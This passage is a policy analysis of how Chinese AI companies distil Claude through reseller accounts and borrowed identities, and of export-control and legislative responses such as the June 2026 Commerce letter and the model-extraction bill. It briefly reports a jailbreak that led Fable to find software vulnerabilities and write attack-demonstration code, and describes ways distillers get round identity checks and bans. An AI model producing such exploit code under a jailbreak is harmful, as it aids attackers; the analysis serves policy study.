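Even Alibaba's accounts, which averaged 860 exchanges a day, were not extraordinarily busy. A programmer's AI agent making 50 requests per task would pass that number on its eighteenth task of the day. To catch the average Moonshot account, Anthropic would have needed a limit of about five exchanges a day, which would also flag many ordinary customers. A few accounts may have been much more active than average, but Anthropic has not published the distribution.

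Linking accounts by identity could help detect resellers that reuse the same people's documents. If a reseller opened 20,000 accounts with documents from 200 people, each person would have 100 accounts and, at February's average, about 67,000 exchanges, so a limit per person would expose the operation. Linking would not help if the reseller found 20,000 people willing to lend their names, because each would have only one account with about 670 exchanges.

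Anthropic already links accounts in other ways. For example, it noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. A verified identity would give it another way to link them, and would probably be harder to replace than an email address or a payment card.

### Borrowed identities

How much a KYC rule would slow distillers therefore depends on the price of a borrowed identity. If one cost $20 (an invented figure), 24,000 of them would cost $480,000, or three cents for each of February's 16 million exchanges. A large company could easily afford that. But if Anthropic closed each account after 50 exchanges, the cost would rise to 40 cents per exchange. Identity checks are much more useful to a provider that detects distillers quickly.

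Account sellers have already adapted to Anthropic's checks. In late November, Antipov (2026) reported in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that Chinese sellers were using forged documents and looking for real people to pose as account holders. This suggests that the checks have become a nuisance to them. It does not show how often the forgeries and stand-ins pass, or whether distillers are buying these accounts along with ordinary users.

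A verified account holder may also know nothing about the distiller. Anthropic found that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, moving to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Even a perfect identity check on those accounts might have identified only a reseller, and not which of its customers sent each request. A rule would therefore have to require intermediaries to keep records of their own users.

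Checks on ownership might have been more useful in the case of MiniMax. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company that had no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes MiniMax used it to collect users' exchanges for training. If providers had to identify their customers' beneficial owners, as banks do, they would have had to ask who controlled the shell company. MiniMax could have lied, but it would have needed false ownership records as well as a company with an unfamiliar name.

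No check on new customers would catch all distillation. Resellers use API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software) stolen from legitimate companies, which would already have passed verification. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it could train on Claude's answers without opening an account for that purpose.

### Evidence of continued access

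Chinese companies and individuals have continued to use American models despite the regional bans. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in July that companies including the payments firm Ant Financial had used workarounds to access Claude Code. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a fast-growing trade in access to Claude. Many of the buyers may be programmers with no interest in distillation.

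Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the Reuters article as carried by AsiaOne on 17 November, includes an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen model further.

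Eight accounts would have been enough to collect 5,000 answers at the average rate per account in Anthropic's February count. A project of that size would stay under any sensible volume limit, and one person with a genuine ID could do it alone. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reusing an expensive answer many times. A later identity check cannot prevent a developer from reusing answers already saved.

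The review is weaker evidence about whether recent checks work. The latest of the dated projects that AsiaOne describes appeared in a February 2026 paper, two months before Anthropic introduced identity checks. Those projects used OpenAI's models, so they show that OpenAI's regional ban had not kept its models' answers out of Chinese training data, but not whether Anthropic's October changes failed.

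American officials have also asked China for help. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce officials complained to Chinese regulators about companies collecting American models' outputs. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. American companies will probably have to verify Chinese users without the Chinese government's cooperation.

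### The cost of checking

Voluntary checks require companies to turn away paying customers. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had breached its terms. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* put that revenue at roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers all breaches, so distillers may account for only a small part, but Anthropic has separately said that rejecting distillers cost it meaningful revenue. A binding rule would stop a less careful competitor from profiting by accepting the customers Anthropic refuses.

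Small companies would find such a rule harder to follow. Anthropic can pay Persona and employ people to handle appeals, while a start-up might struggle to investigate the owners of a foreign customer. But exempting all small companies would be risky, because distillers look for weak safeguards. When Zhipu gave up on Fable, its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. It would make more sense to exempt less capable models, as well as open-weight models, since people can download those without an account anyway.

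Privacy is a more serious objection, because an identity check can link a person's chatbot conversations to their passport. Anthropic says that Persona stores the documents and selfies, that Anthropic can look at them when necessary, and that it does not use them to train models. But both companies would have to comply with a valid legal demand for the records. A reporting duty modelled on banking would go further by requiring the provider to send the government information about suspicious customers without waiting for a demand.

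Foreign governments might object if American AI companies had to report unusual requests to Washington. When Commerce proposed its cloud rule, French AI experts warned President Macron that American reporting requirements threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance", according to Allison and Triolo. A company in Paris could reasonably prefer a French model to avoid such reporting. Allison and Triolo suggested having companies report to their own governments, which would then share selected information. This would be slower, but it might keep some foreign customers.

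Anthropic's checks already seem to be shutting out people who have nothing to do with Chinese AI companies. Users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). One of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and its help page does not list nationality as a reason for a ban.

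Chinese passport holders have had inconsistent results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Some kept their accounts after a check, but another said Anthropic approved them on 31 October, then reviewed them again on 12 November and closed the account. These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may have broken rules they did not mention. By that date, Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed, so outsiders could not compare the number of resellers stopped with the number of legitimate customers lost.

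## Treating access to a model as an export

Export law could turn some of a distiller's breaches of contract into crimes. If answering a Chinese customer's prompt counts as an export, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for it, and people who sell access without one could face criminal charges. The Commerce Department first claimed this power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use two of its models. It dropped the requirement 18 days later. Many lawyers doubted it had the authority, and its reasons seem to have had little to do with distillation.

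### Technology, release and deemed export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), reproduces the EAR's definition of technology as information "necessary for" developing, producing, using, maintaining or repairing an item. The information can take any form, such as a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. The list of forms includes "models", but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters did not mean AI models like Claude.

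Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology or source code by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals it, or by sharing it in speech or writing.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a "deemed export", which the regulations treat as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a temporary visa, the law treats the designs as having gone to India.

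BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information from these rules, along with any information that does not meet the definition of technology. Even an export that the EAR cover needs a licence only if another rule requires one, for example because BIS has put the item on its control list or restricted the recipient.

### Weights, access and outputs

An export control on AI could apply to a model's weights, to the use of the model through an API, or to its individual answers. People who talk about "controlling models" often do not say which they mean.

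The weights are the easiest to fit into export law. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein, calls them "the actual technology item itself", since anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). In May, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Even if enforced, the rule would have done almost nothing about distillation, because a distiller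 never receives the weights.

Until June 2026, Commerce's settled position was that a foreigner who uses software on a remote server does not receive an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. BIS said this in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The opinions were still on its website when it sent Anthropic the letter, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry had relied on them.

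Members of Congress shared this reading. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Mike Lawler, the Republican who sponsored it, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). He and his colleagues were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the House text covers a foreign person's access over a network to any item under American export jurisdiction if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk. One cosponsor said the bill was limited to users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though the House text contains no such limit.

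IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* concludes that the House bill could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate version applies only to rented computing infrastructure and only to users from four countries, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary Claude subscription.

Apart from access to a model, some of its outputs may already need an export licence. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the definition of technology depends on the content of the information, regardless of whether an engineer or a language model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on weapons-related subjects, asking straightforward questions without jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one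 category that would likely fall under the State Department's separate controls on military technology, though nobody tested the accuracy of the answers by building anything from them.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to secure software. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter about both from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

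Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports without BIS first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS normally uses these letters to stop chip companies from supplying specific customers in China. Lutnick instead required a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign person in any country, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

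He cited two powers. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second power.

Neither legal basis fits well. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence gives little reason to stop a Canadian accountant from using Claude. The 2018 Act requires Commerce to consult other agencies and the public before it identifies an emerging technology. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had done so. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capabilities but had not been restricted.

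Lutnick's wording left some doubt about whether he meant to cover ordinary users. He referred to the "sending or taking of the model" out of the country, and IAPS thought it unclear whether this included using a model without receiving its weights. Mayer Brown read the letter as treating API access as a release. Anthropic assumed the same and, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

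### What prompted the letter

The most immediate cause was a jailbreak of Fable. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with the administration about it. David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI czar but still advised Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

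Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had good reason to want that result. But if the findings are right, foreign military intelligence lost very little when Fable went offline.

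Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. He relied on one unnamed person, and Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Albergotti wrote that China could attempt distillation with such access, but he did not say that officials had given this as a reason.

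Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing to allow some military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

None of these accounts mentions OpenAI's February memo. Distillation may have contributed to the concern about Chinese access, but there is no good evidence that the memo prompted the letter.

### How the restriction ended

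More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon asked the administration to lift the letter's restrictions. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The American company, which has staff in Canada, argued among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the 2018 Act.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which said appropriate safeguards were now in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption covered the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable.

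Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, ending the licence requirement, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

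Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so it never tested the legal theory Commerce had used against it. The threat of a similar letter may now be enough to make companies comply with government requests. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners. A June executive order had set up a voluntary system for the government to examine such models before release. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the system can be if a company that stays out risks an export order.

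The shutdown also weakens the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. In the five weeks between Fable's launch and K3's, ordinary customers could use Fable for only about three days in June and two weeks in July.

Even if Lutnick had kept the restriction, it would not have covered most of the distillation that Anthropic later reported, which targeted Claude models that the letter did not mention.

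### The argument from distillation

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicted that Commerce would use distillation to defend its claim over access. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. A model's answers carry some of its capability.
2. A distiller can collect enough of them to train that capability into another model.
3. Information that makes this possible is "technology" under the EAR.
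4. So a company that sells access to the model releases technology to the buyer.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good, since Anthropic's distillation experiment produced a better model when the training data contained more of Claude's reasoning.

The third step is much weaker, because it infers that Claude's answers are necessary from the fact that they are useful. A Chinese developer can also get worked programming problems from its own models, open-weight models or programmers it hires. Claude's answers may be better without being necessary. The information must also be necessary for some item, presumably the student model, but the entry BIS created for closed model weights is in the rule it stopped enforcing. BIS could still require a licence because of who the buyer is, but it would first have to establish that the answers are technology.

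The conclusion is also too broad. It covers every foreign customer on the grounds that any of them might distil Claude, though hardly any customers do. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce could avoid this objection by applying the argument only to customers who distil, but it would then have to identify them, which American developers already struggle to do.

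Harvard Law Review compares access to a model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a version called object code, which is almost unreadable. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, but the EAR expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled.

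The case against treating model access as an export may be even stronger than the comparison with reverse engineering suggests. An engineer who reconstructs source code gets something close to the original program, while a distiller gets a different model that behaves somewhat like the original. Commerce officials might respond that Chinese companies already distill models, which is true, but people also reverse-engineer software all the time.

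The exception for object code helps less with customers abroad, because it applies only to releases inside the United States. Sending a program to Hangzhou is an export in any form. The old BIS opinions provide a better argument for a user there, because Anthropic keeps the program on its own servers and sends only the output.

### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein suggests a way around the difficulty with release. A customer plainly receives the model's answer. If that answer contains information necessary to develop or use an item the EAR cover, such as software for conducting cyberattacks, it is arguably technology that the developer has released.

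He is more cautious about using this to justify a ban on all foreign access. That justification would depend on whether Anthropic's filters could stop the dangerous answers, which Anthropic and the government disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named two models but did not mention outputs or identify which controlled items they would help someone build.

Just Security examines what the theory would mean for developers. The exporter would most likely be the company that built and runs the model, because it decides who can use it. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a company might be liable even if a user had jailbroken the model. The exclusion for published information would protect many answers, since models often repeat what is already on public websites. But a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a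 private reply to one customer is not a publication.

Treating access to a model as an export is the most convincing legal basis for controlling what the model sends abroad. But it has very little bearing on distillation, because distillers mostly want good answers to ordinary problems, and most of those answers fall outside the export-control definition of technology.

### A million coding answers

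Suppose a developer in Hangzhou pays a reseller in Singapore for a million worked programming problems. The reseller gets them from Claude through about 1,500 accounts. Whether anyone has exported anything depends on the theory:

| Theory | Has Anthropic made an export that BIS could license? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control on weights | No | The weights stay on Anthropic's servers |
| BIS opinions of 2009 to 2014 | No | The reseller only uses software remotely |
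| Letter of 12 June, extended to this model | Yes, if using a model counts as a release | The reseller is a foreign person |
| House bill on remote access | Probably, if the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk | A foreign person uses the model over a network |
| Argument from distillation | Doubtful | The answers are useful, but hardly "necessary" |
| Outputs as technology | Only for a few answers | Most programming answers do not help build a controlled item |

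Under the outputs theory, someone would have to examine the answers. If one in a thousand contained controlled information (an invented rate), Anthropic would need a licence for 1,000 out of a million answers. If it blocked those instead, the Chinese developer could still train on the other 999,000.

Commerce might argue that the million answers together are technology even if no single answer is. It would then have to decide how many answers are enough, whether 1,000 or 500,000. A reseller could also split the purchase among several American companies so that none of them supplied the full million.

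The theory behind the June letter would cover the entire purchase, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve the reseller even if it had believed the reseller was an ordinary software company. If the reseller had instead used a company incorporated in the United States, Anthropic's customer would have been American, and the reseller would probably have become the exporter when it sent the answers to Hangzhou.

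Treating access to a model as an export could turn some breaches of a developer's terms into crimes, giving prosecutors a tool they lack now. This is the best practical reason to control access. The change would matter most for resellers with people, companies or money in the United States, and much less for those that operate entirely from Singapore or Shenzhen.

Treating access as an export might also put Anthropic, the victim of the distillation, in violation of the law. A company that discovered it had given a million unlicensed answers would have to consider the penalties before telling the government or its competitors. Anthropic might have published much less in September if each exchange had been a possible export violation. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting companies that report distillation promptly and take reasonable steps to verify their customers' identities.

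The June letter relied on a concern about military intelligence. The evidence for that concern is now somewhat stronger, because one of the customers whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude probably had military ties. Commerce could use this evidence to justify a licence requirement for Moonshot, but hardly one for every foreigner.

### Licensing volume

Export officials and company lawyers normally examine a transaction before it happens. Deciding whether a control applies to a technical document can take an expert hours, according to Just Security. Claude could write the million coding answers in a day, but reviewing them at one hour each would take one expert about 500 working years.

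The right decision also depends on the user's nationality and location. In Just Security's example, the same transfer might need no licence if it went to a Canadian in Canada, might be a deemed export if it went to a South African in the United States, and might be forbidden if it went to a Russian in Russia. A model cannot verify these details from a prompt, and a distiller will lie about them. After the June letter, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship and nationality.

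Requiring licences for customers would be far easier than requiring them for the answers a model gives. But Lutnick's letter would have required licences for foreign users worldwide, and Commerce had no published standard for granting them. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use a temporary category in its regulations to set technical thresholds, so developers would at least know which models needed a licence.

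BIS would still have to decide what the thresholds were for. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model only if it gives adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere and controlling any model with a sensitive capability. The first approach would keep controls rare but require BIS to know what every other model can do. The second could cover nearly every frontier model, but it is easier to administer, and Hoefer, a government relations strategist, worries that officials will drift towards it for that reason.

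Distillation makes it harder to decide which models to restrict, because distillers denied the best programming model would turn to the next best. Restricting every good one would require a licensing system for one of the most common commercial uses of AI.

### Allies and foreign employees

The June shutdown hurt people Washington had no reason to keep out. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allied countries had lost tools they were using for cyber defence. Fortune (2026) reported that politicians abroad called more loudly for "sovereign AI", meaning models their own countries control. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, wrote that the order had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

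A company in Munich that lost access to its best model on a Friday evening has a good reason not to depend on an American model again, and it can download a Chinese one for free. HSF Kramer has advised companies to review their contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access.

Commerce could avoid most of this damage by restricting only Chinese customers. Distillers could evade that rule through resellers in other countries, as they already evade Anthropic's own ban. The rule would still let prosecutors charge any reseller they caught. A rule broad enough to cover the resellers in advance would also cover many innocent foreign customers.

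The deemed export rule also causes problems inside American AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers. Even a control limited to weights could stop some of them from working on the models they helped build. Rozenshtein pointed out that the June order might have barred some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak that worried the government. Lutnick's second letter removed that obstacle for Mythos.

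### Free speech

The EAR exclude published information and widely distributed software, partly to protect free speech. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have argued that this exclusion covered Fable. The exclusion is an odd fit, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable but had never offered copies of it.

Legion LegalTech made the related argument in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are "informational materials," a category that includes books and films. Congress has barred the President from restricting such materials using emergency economic powers, the basis for many American sanctions. But Commerce relied mainly on the 2018 Act, which has no equivalent limit, so the argument would be more useful against sanctions than against an export control.

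The constitutional question would remain under either law. Hoefer considers it settled, after the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s, that the government can control the export of intangible code. Requiring permission before a foreigner may read a model's answers would go considerably further, since most answers are ordinary prose about ordinary subjects. It would also affect Americans who want to discuss a model's answers with foreign colleagues. A court would probably accept a narrow control on working attack code more readily than a licence requirement for everything Claude writes to a foreigner.

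## The House bill against model extraction

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would define distillation without permission as a "model extraction attack", require the government to determine which foreigners have carried out such attacks, and make them eligible for the Entity List and for sanctions. This approach avoids the question of whether a model's answer is an export. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 April 2026 with Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, a local radio report, mentions complaints from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the February memo was probably one of several causes.

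The original bill, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would require the State Department to assess who was responsible and publish a list of attackers, and the Commerce Department to report the findings to Congress. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted Huizenga's technical amendment, which moved State's duties to Commerce, according to IAPS. Huizenga kept that change in June, when he tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is otherwise almost identical to the original. Oddly, Commerce would now write the diplomatic strategy for working with allies, though it would have to coordinate with State and other departments.

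### Whom the bill covers

The bill would protect American companies' "closed-source" models, meaning those whose owners keep the weights private, set terms of use and control access through an API or similar interface. It would not cover distillation of open-weight models. A company qualifies as an owner if its contracts let it restrict access, so OpenAI would not have to show that it owns the copyright in its models' answers.

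A foreign person or organisation can become an "entity of concern" in three ways:

- It is in a country of concern, or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.
- It operates under the direction or control of such an entity.
- It is conducting or attempting a model extraction attack, wherever it is.

The countries of concern are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. Commerce could add others from an existing export-control list. But the third route makes the choice of countries less important, because under it any foreign entity that distills becomes an entity of concern.

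The bill puts resellers in a separate category, "fraudulent account network providers", which it defines as foreign entities that knowingly provide accounts to entities of concern whose location would otherwise bar them from a model. A reseller would qualify even if it served only ordinary Chinese programmers who did no distillation, because the bill counts every foreign person in China, including Chinese citizens, as an entity of concern. The bill exempts services that merely disguise a user's location to help people in the countries it covers use the internet for free expression.

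### The definition of an attack

A model extraction attack is the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of three tests:

1. It gets round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to develop, train or improve another model.

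The word "or" joins the tests, so meeting any one is enough. A customer who gives a real name, pays the bill and connects from a permitted country can still commit an attack by breaking the contract. The definition also sets no minimum number of queries, so it would cover the Shanghai researchers who collected about 5,000 answers from o1 as well as Alibaba with its 151 million exchanges. Kratsios had limited his promises in NSTM-4 to "industrial-scale" distillation, but Huizenga did not include a similar limit.

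Developers rarely see what customers do with a model's answers, so the bill lets officials infer a customer's purpose from the circumstances. They may consider the volume and pattern of the queries, how much they focus on particular capabilities, whether several accounts act together, and whether the activity matches the development of another model. Anthropic used similar evidence against MiniMax.

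This kind of evidence could lead officials to mistake an ordinary comparison between models for distillation. A Chinese company about to release a programming model might give Claude thousands of programming problems to see how the two compare. Its queries would be numerous, concentrated on one skill and timed to its own release. The company would probably also use a disguised account, which would satisfy the first two tests. The bill does not specify how certain officials must be or give the company a chance to explain.

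The definition may also miss some distillers because it depends on querying a model. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It could argue that it had not queried the model, although whoever sold the transcripts might have committed an attack by collecting them for training.

### The assessment and the reports

Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine which entities of concern had conducted attacks and which were fraudulent account network providers. It would also identify the countries involved, any help from their governments and, where possible, the locations of the resellers' offices and data centres. Commerce would estimate how many attacks were attempted over the previous two calendar years and assess the economic and security consequences of those that succeeded. It would have to consult the American developers,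 who could decline to take part.

Just Security argues that the assessment is important, particularly because it could establish how much each Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. The public evidence does not settle that question, but the bill does not clearly require Commerce to answer it. Commerce could describe the consequences of distillation in general terms without estimating how much Claude's answers improved any particular model. Explicitly requiring that estimate would be a small change and would improve the bill considerably.

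Commerce's report to Congress would be due after 210 days, with annual updates for three years. It would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. A separate public report on how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks would be due on the same day. This provision is one of the closest to OpenAI's February request, which asked for best practices.

Commerce would also set up a channel for developers to report attacks and resellers voluntarily and in confidence. The bill sets no deadline for this. Just Security presumes that the government would send information back to the developers, but the text provides only for companies to inform Commerce.

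### The public list

Commerce would use the assessment to compile an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website. The list would name people and organisations that had conducted or directed attacks "in the past year", and Commerce could publish it for up to five years. A reseller that only supplied accounts would apparently not appear.

The one-year limit could make the assessment's coverage depend arbitrarily on when the bill became law. If that happened on 31 December 2026, the assessment would be due on 29 June 2027. Counting back a year from that date, DeepSeek's July 2026 campaign against Claude would qualify by only a few days. Xiaomi's campaign in March and April 2026 would be too old, as would everything that the NSA, CISA and FBI attributed to DeepSeek in their September advisory. If the bill became law in March 2027 and Commerce took the full 180 days, the July campaign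 would also be too old.

Commerce could not publish a developer's confidential information without its permission. The restriction makes sense because account records can reveal innocent customers' details and the developer's detection methods. But those records are likely to be the main evidence, so the public might see an accusation without the evidence for it.

### The Entity List vote and sanctions

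The bill would require the government's End-User Review Committee to vote within 210 days on adding attackers and resellers to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American exports. The vote would also cover affiliates in which they own at least half. The committee could vote against adding them.

As drafted, this requirement covers only entities that carry out or facilitate attacks after Commerce finishes its first assessment, because Section 5(a) refers to the routine assessments that follow. The June text kept that wording. If Commerce took its full 180 days, only 30 days would remain for a new attack to happen and for officials to trace it before the vote was due, so the committee might have nobody to vote on. The companies in the first assessment, presumably including DeepSeek and Moonshot, would not face the mandatory vote unless they carried out or facilitated another attack.

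IAPS summarises the vote as covering "identified entities" in general, which may be what Huizenga intended. The limit could also be deliberate, to give companies a chance to stop. Either way, it restricts only what the committee must do. BIS can propose any of these companies for the Entity List with or without the bill.

The sanctions provision is broader and would allow, but not require, the President to use IEEPA to block the American property and transactions of entities that Commerce identified in the first assessment or a later one. Just Security points out that Congress could use the list and the annual updates to check whether sanctions followed, which would put some pressure on a President who preferred not to impose them.

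An independent reseller in Singapore might avoid sanctions because of another drafting gap. The first assessment and the sanctions apply to entities of concern, a category that does not automatically include resellers. The Singapore company is not in China, might not take orders from anyone there, and could argue that its customers conduct the attacks. The later assessments cover resellers whether or not they are entities of concern, so the company could still face an Entity List vote. IAPS suggested using "entities of concern" in the voting provision for consistency, but that might let the reseller escape both penalties. Congress could instead add fraudulent account network providers to the definition of an entity of concern.

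### Three cases

The definitions have very different effects on a Chinese laboratory, a French start-up and an American university:

| Case | Is it an attack? | Is it an entity of concern? | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory uses false accounts to train a model on Claude's answers | Yes, under all three tests | Yes, by location | Public listing, sanctions and, for attacks after the first assessment, an Entity List vote |
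| A French start-up pays under its own name but trains a model against the terms | Yes, under the third test | Yes, while it is distilling | The same |
| An American university distils a model with the owner's permission | No | No | None |

Huizenga had the Chinese laboratory in mind. Officials would still have to link the accounts to the right company, which is difficult when several companies use the same pool of accounts, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did.

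Suppose the French start-up sells customer-service software. Without disguising anything, it buys 20,000 of Claude's answers and trains a small model on them, which its contract forbids. Commerce would probably ignore this, but the bill requires it to identify and list the entities that have conducted attacks, with no exception for minor cases. The start-up might avoid being listed if it stopped in time, because the third route to becoming an entity of concern is written in the present tense. A Chinese company would still be an entity of concern after it stopped.

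The bill would not penalize an American start-up for doing the same thing, or xAI for distilling OpenAI's models, because entities of concern must be foreign. Treating American and foreign companies differently makes sense if the aim is to counter foreign governments, but it is hard to justify for a French company selling customer-service software.

The university is safe twice over, since it is American and has permission. A university in Toronto would depend entirely on the permission.

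### Contracts and federal penalties

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to making federal sanctions depend on companies' terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. If Anthropic forbade customers to train any model, even a spam filter, on Claude's answers, that would widen the reach of a federal law without a vote in Congress.

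The terms of use may also be legally weak. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) points out that people regularly violate such terms and questions whether the terms mean much. A foreign company could therefore face sanctions for breaking a clause that an American court might not enforce.

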